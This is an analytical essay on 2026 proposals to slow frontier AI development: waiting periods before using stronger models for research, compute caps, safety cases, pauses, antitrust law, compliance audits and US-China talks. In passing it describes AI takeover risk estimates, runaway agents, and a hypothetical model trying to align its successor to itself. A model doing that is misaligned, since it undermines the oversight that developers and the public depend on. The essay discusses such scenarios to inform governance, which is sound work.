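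In September, Amodei proposed three steps, each needing more parties to agree than the one before. First, every leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Next, with their governments' help, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, while the United States kept its controls on chip exports. Amodei does not insist on this order.

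In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, adds that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, so that states could go further. The table compares each principle with what Anthropic already does.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
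|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or assessors it licenses, with power to block releases and training | Invites outside reviews, which cannot block anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at every leading company | Has started working with them |
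| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to improve later ones | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | A government agency blocks models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed one training run by at least six weeks and paused new frontier releases |

The most far-reaching proposal is to give an agency the power to block training. As Parekh observes, combining this power with capability thresholds would come close to requiring a licence to train, because the agency could stop a model that posed no immediate danger.

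Anthropic's own steps are much smaller, and Amodei describes them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as Anthropic's 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Embedded evaluators could make Anthropic's slowdowns verifiable, but the slowdowns are not yet predictable because the company can end its experiments whenever it likes.

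### How a waiting period acts on self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement speeds up because each new model helps build the next. A waiting period weakens this loop by making researchers use an older model. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor without stopping it.

Suppose researchers would need 12 months without AI to produce each new generation of models, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The table shows how long each generation takes with and without a two-month wait.

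| Generation | No wait | Two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 7 months |
| Third | 3 months | 4 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Total | 22.5 months | 25.5 months |

After the first generation is ready, researchers must work at the old speed for two more months, completing two of the 12 months of work needed for the second generation. They do the other ten months of work at double speed, in five months. The second generation therefore takes seven months instead of six. Each two-month wait delays progress by only one month, because research continues at half the speed that the new model would allow.

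By the same reasoning, a 14-day wait would delay research by seven days per generation, or three weeks in total. Either wait would cause much less delay if the new model were only slightly better than the old one. If the new model sped up research by 10%, a 60-day wait would delay research by about five days.

The wait has more effect as self-improvement gets faster. It would increase the time needed to develop the fifth generation from about three weeks to six, and researchers would finish before they were allowed to use the fourth. From then on, the model they used would always be at least one generation behind their newest. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since the wait slows development most when a fast takeoff makes development most dangerous. People who doubt that a fast takeoff will happen also have less reason to object, because they would expect the wait to delay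 development only slightly.

A waiting period can also help alignment if it lets safety and security researchers use the new model immediately, as Anthropic's version does, according to Parekh. In the example, they could work twice as fast as the capability researchers for two months in every generation. Few other proposals would directly speed up alignment research more than capability research. But much AI research serves both purposes, so somebody would have to decide which projects may use the new model.

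Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano about superintelligence, would start the waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (Yedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that using a powerful model to build its successor is even riskier than releasing it, so a company that does not trust a model enough to release it should not use it for self-improvement either. Under this rule, Anthropic's current pause in releases would also stop it from using its newest models for research. However, the rule would give a company in a hurry a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready.

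### The modelled delays

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time Amodei's proposals would gain. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest takeoff model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
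| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

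Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer. The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait generously assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, and Congress is very unlikely to pass it by January. The 14-day estimates assume that Anthropic continues its experiment throughout takeoff, which it has not promised to do. Gould and Bostock's results are similar, but they give little independent support because they come from the same group's model.

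All of these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two". The longest is five months. Gould and Bostock's are 126 and 37 days because, they explain, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest.

A longer wait would gain more time in total, but less for each day of waiting. In their results, each day of a 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay on average, and each day of a 60-day wait produces 2.1. If the ratio stayed at 2.1, companies would have to wait almost six months to gain a year, and longer if it kept falling. Amodei's proposed law would allow this, because a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Whether the agency would use that power is therefore more important than the initial wait he proposes.

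The six-week delay gains so little because it affects only pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so a run that starts in January will probably be more efficient than one that started in November. Lifland thinks the estimated gain is slightly too low.

But Anthropic also delayed the run to give itself time to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, is moving more than 100 others, and says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These changes could matter more than three days of delay, especially if they prevent a rival from stealing a model. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

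### Capping the computing power for AI research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that it uses to make its models more capable. In their hypothetical example, this share falls from 64% to about 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to about 51%, so the company earns money from computers that would otherwise have sped up the race.

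They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. Parrack's estimates, which roughly follow the square-root rule, suggest that this is plausible. Under that rule, a cut from 64% to 15% would about halve the speed of research, so a year's worth of progress would take two years.

A cap could therefore gain as much time as the lower end of Amodei's range. Amodei mentioned a cap as an option in September, but Parekh reports that he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A cap would slow careful and careless companies equally.

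The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a cap on a fixed share of computing power gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, although time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with alignment. A long waiting period has little effect at first and more once self-improvement speeds up. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, but would settle for whichever is more feasible.

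Giving safety researchers more computing power could reduce the danger without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes the extra computing power from its customers instead of its capability researchers. If the company makes most of the shift early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, although dangerous AI arrives on the same date. Cutting capability research as well lowered the chance by less than one more percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested. That result applies only within a limit on how much service customers can lose. It still shows that months of delay are an incomplete measure of a slowdown, because some of the benefit comes from how a company uses its resources.

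### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Under pacing based on safety cases, a company must convince independent auditors before going ahead. Amodei's thresholds are similar, since a company could pass each one only with matching improvements in safety and security.

The safety-case rule is attractive because it targets danger rather than speed. The AI Futures Project wrote in July that if a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, a general slowdown does not fix the problem, but the rule would make the company withdraw the model until it had a remedy. It added that the rule rewards companies for choosing safer designs that cost more to run.

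In the project's example, a limit on risk reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three leading companies, the limit would allow each a risk of roughly 1% a month. This is far looser than American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but it might still be hard to meet while AI was improving rapidly.

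One of the two main objections in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) is that a rule about dangerous models leaves out other dangers. If a company is close to building a model it could not safely use, a thief may take the methods and build the model elsewhere. A company that waits until the last moment to stop may also be unable to stop quickly enough.

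The other reason is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research supports this concern, since the company and METR interpreted the same confidential evidence differently.

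Westover's objection is mostly about timing. Governments could apply a waiting period or a cap now, because both use quantities an inspector can count, such as days or computing hours. They could then develop better risk assessments in the time gained. Amodei could rightly reply that such a rule would also delay safe models, including ones that could help with medicine, but Westover proposes a delay of only two or three months, and it would restrict their use in AI research rather than in hospitals.

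### Pausing for a deal, or stopping altogether

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would give the American government time to negotiate with China and show that it was serious. The goal would be an international ban or a slowdown agreement such as the one the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040: Plan A*. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead, and the government would try to slow China down.

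A domestic pause could be quite simple. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. But people could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might produce training data in advance for use after the pause.

Plan A is more elaborate because two rival states would have to trust it. It would make all AI research public, which would help each side check on the other and weaken the incentive to make discoveries, since rivals could use them immediately. A long agreement would build up a compute overhang, which could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

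Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that halting and then resuming in a worse position would likely be a "blunder". He prefers to adjust the speed as conditions change, though he admits that nobody has settled what this means in practice. Lifland's plan partly answers the objection by letting companies resume if China is about to overtake them. But by then the pause would have used up time that the United States might have preferred to save for later.

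The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks none of these measures would slow AI development enough, and argues that the only safe choice is to stop it. He compares it to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he thought Anthropic was offering to slow to about 50. After the second, he revised that figure to 85.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the 14-day waits would gain 84 days in total if six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a loss of control. He calls this assumption optimistic, and he also assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock's model, which allows research to continue, gives 37 days to superintelligence. So his calculation probably overstates how much time the proposal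 he criticizes would gain.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if nobody else does. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that. His argument is much weaker if rivals would take Anthropic's place than if its withdrawal would slow the whole field.

These disagreements depend heavily on how much time alignment needs. If one or two years would be enough, a strict cap or a long waiting period within the United States might gain much of that time. Lifland thinks alignment will take many years, and no domestic measure can gain that much time while China continues. Häggström does not need an estimate, because he would not restart until people knew how to proceed safely.

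### Antitrust law

Companies can slow down together much more easily than alone, but agreeing to do so is risky under American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

On 18 September, six days after he published it, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements of support are not obviously an agreement, since each company could hold the same opinion independently. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed discussions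 about who will slow down and by how much.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded to its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because an exemption for safety could also cover an agreement that mainly protected the leading companies from new competitors.

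The legal risk depends on how the slowdown is arranged. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its research and notifies the others, who then pause related work. Setting this up by private agreement would create a legal risk, because competitors would be promising each other to hold back. A law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 days would avoid that risk, because each company would be obeying the government. Anthropic's 14-day wait also avoids it, because the company acts alone.

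### Checking that companies comply

A company could announce a slowdown and continue its research in secret, so rivals need a way to check. To make a waiting period verifiable, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user annawang, suggests that developers file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. The period starts when the auditor receives the hash, and until it ends the company may use that version only for safety testing. The wait would be ten days at first and might increase to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

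A company might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which produces a significantly more capable model. To prevent this, the post proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up until the rule applies.

A hash identifies a model but does not show what the company does with it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors therefore need to know how a company uses its computers, even under a rule that doesn't mention computing power. Otherwise, the company could run the forbidden model on unmonitored machines.

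Larsen and Dean describe how such disclosures could work. The company logs every task on its chips, along with who started it and which model and data it used. People and AI systems then classify each task as capability research or something else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. The report also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classified as something other than capability research.

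Classification is the hardest part, because an experiment on how models follow instructions may make them both safer and more useful. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have much more to gain from cheating during one. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company capped at 15% could use 21% without being detected, which would weaken the cap but not make it useless.

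Embedded evaluators would make all of this easier, because they could question staff and inspect systems directly. But their work depends on the company's consent. Anthropic, for example, withdrew METR's planned check of how it divides resources between safety and capabilities. A law could make such checks mandatory.

### China

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted completely. This is longer than the American lead, because Chinese progress would slow too. A domestic slowdown could therefore gain about a year at most before American companies had to choose between speeding up and falling behind. The project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

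China has reasons to refuse such an agreement. Its 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* holds that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back. Amodei's plan looks vulnerable to this objection. He wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's supply of chips, and he would slow American companies only as far as their lead allows. A Chinese negotiator could fairly conclude that the agreement would keep China in second place permanently.

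Offering to relax some chip controls in return for inspections might answer that objection, but the United States would give up part of its advantage before anyone knew whether the inspections worked. The inspections would also have to be stricter than those for companies, because a state can hide whole data centres and tamper with its own hardware. The AI Futures Project therefore expects that inspectors would need monitoring equipment attached to the chips.

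Talks between the US and China in 2026 produced channels for communication but no limits. After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

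A hotline between the United States and China could help both governments respond to an attack by runaway agents, and officials who use it may come to trust each other more. But a treaty on the speed of AI development would need agreed measurements, inspectors and penalties, and the two governments have not announced negotiations on any of them. If the United States paused first, as Lifland recommends, its negotiators would have about a year to settle all three before China caught up.
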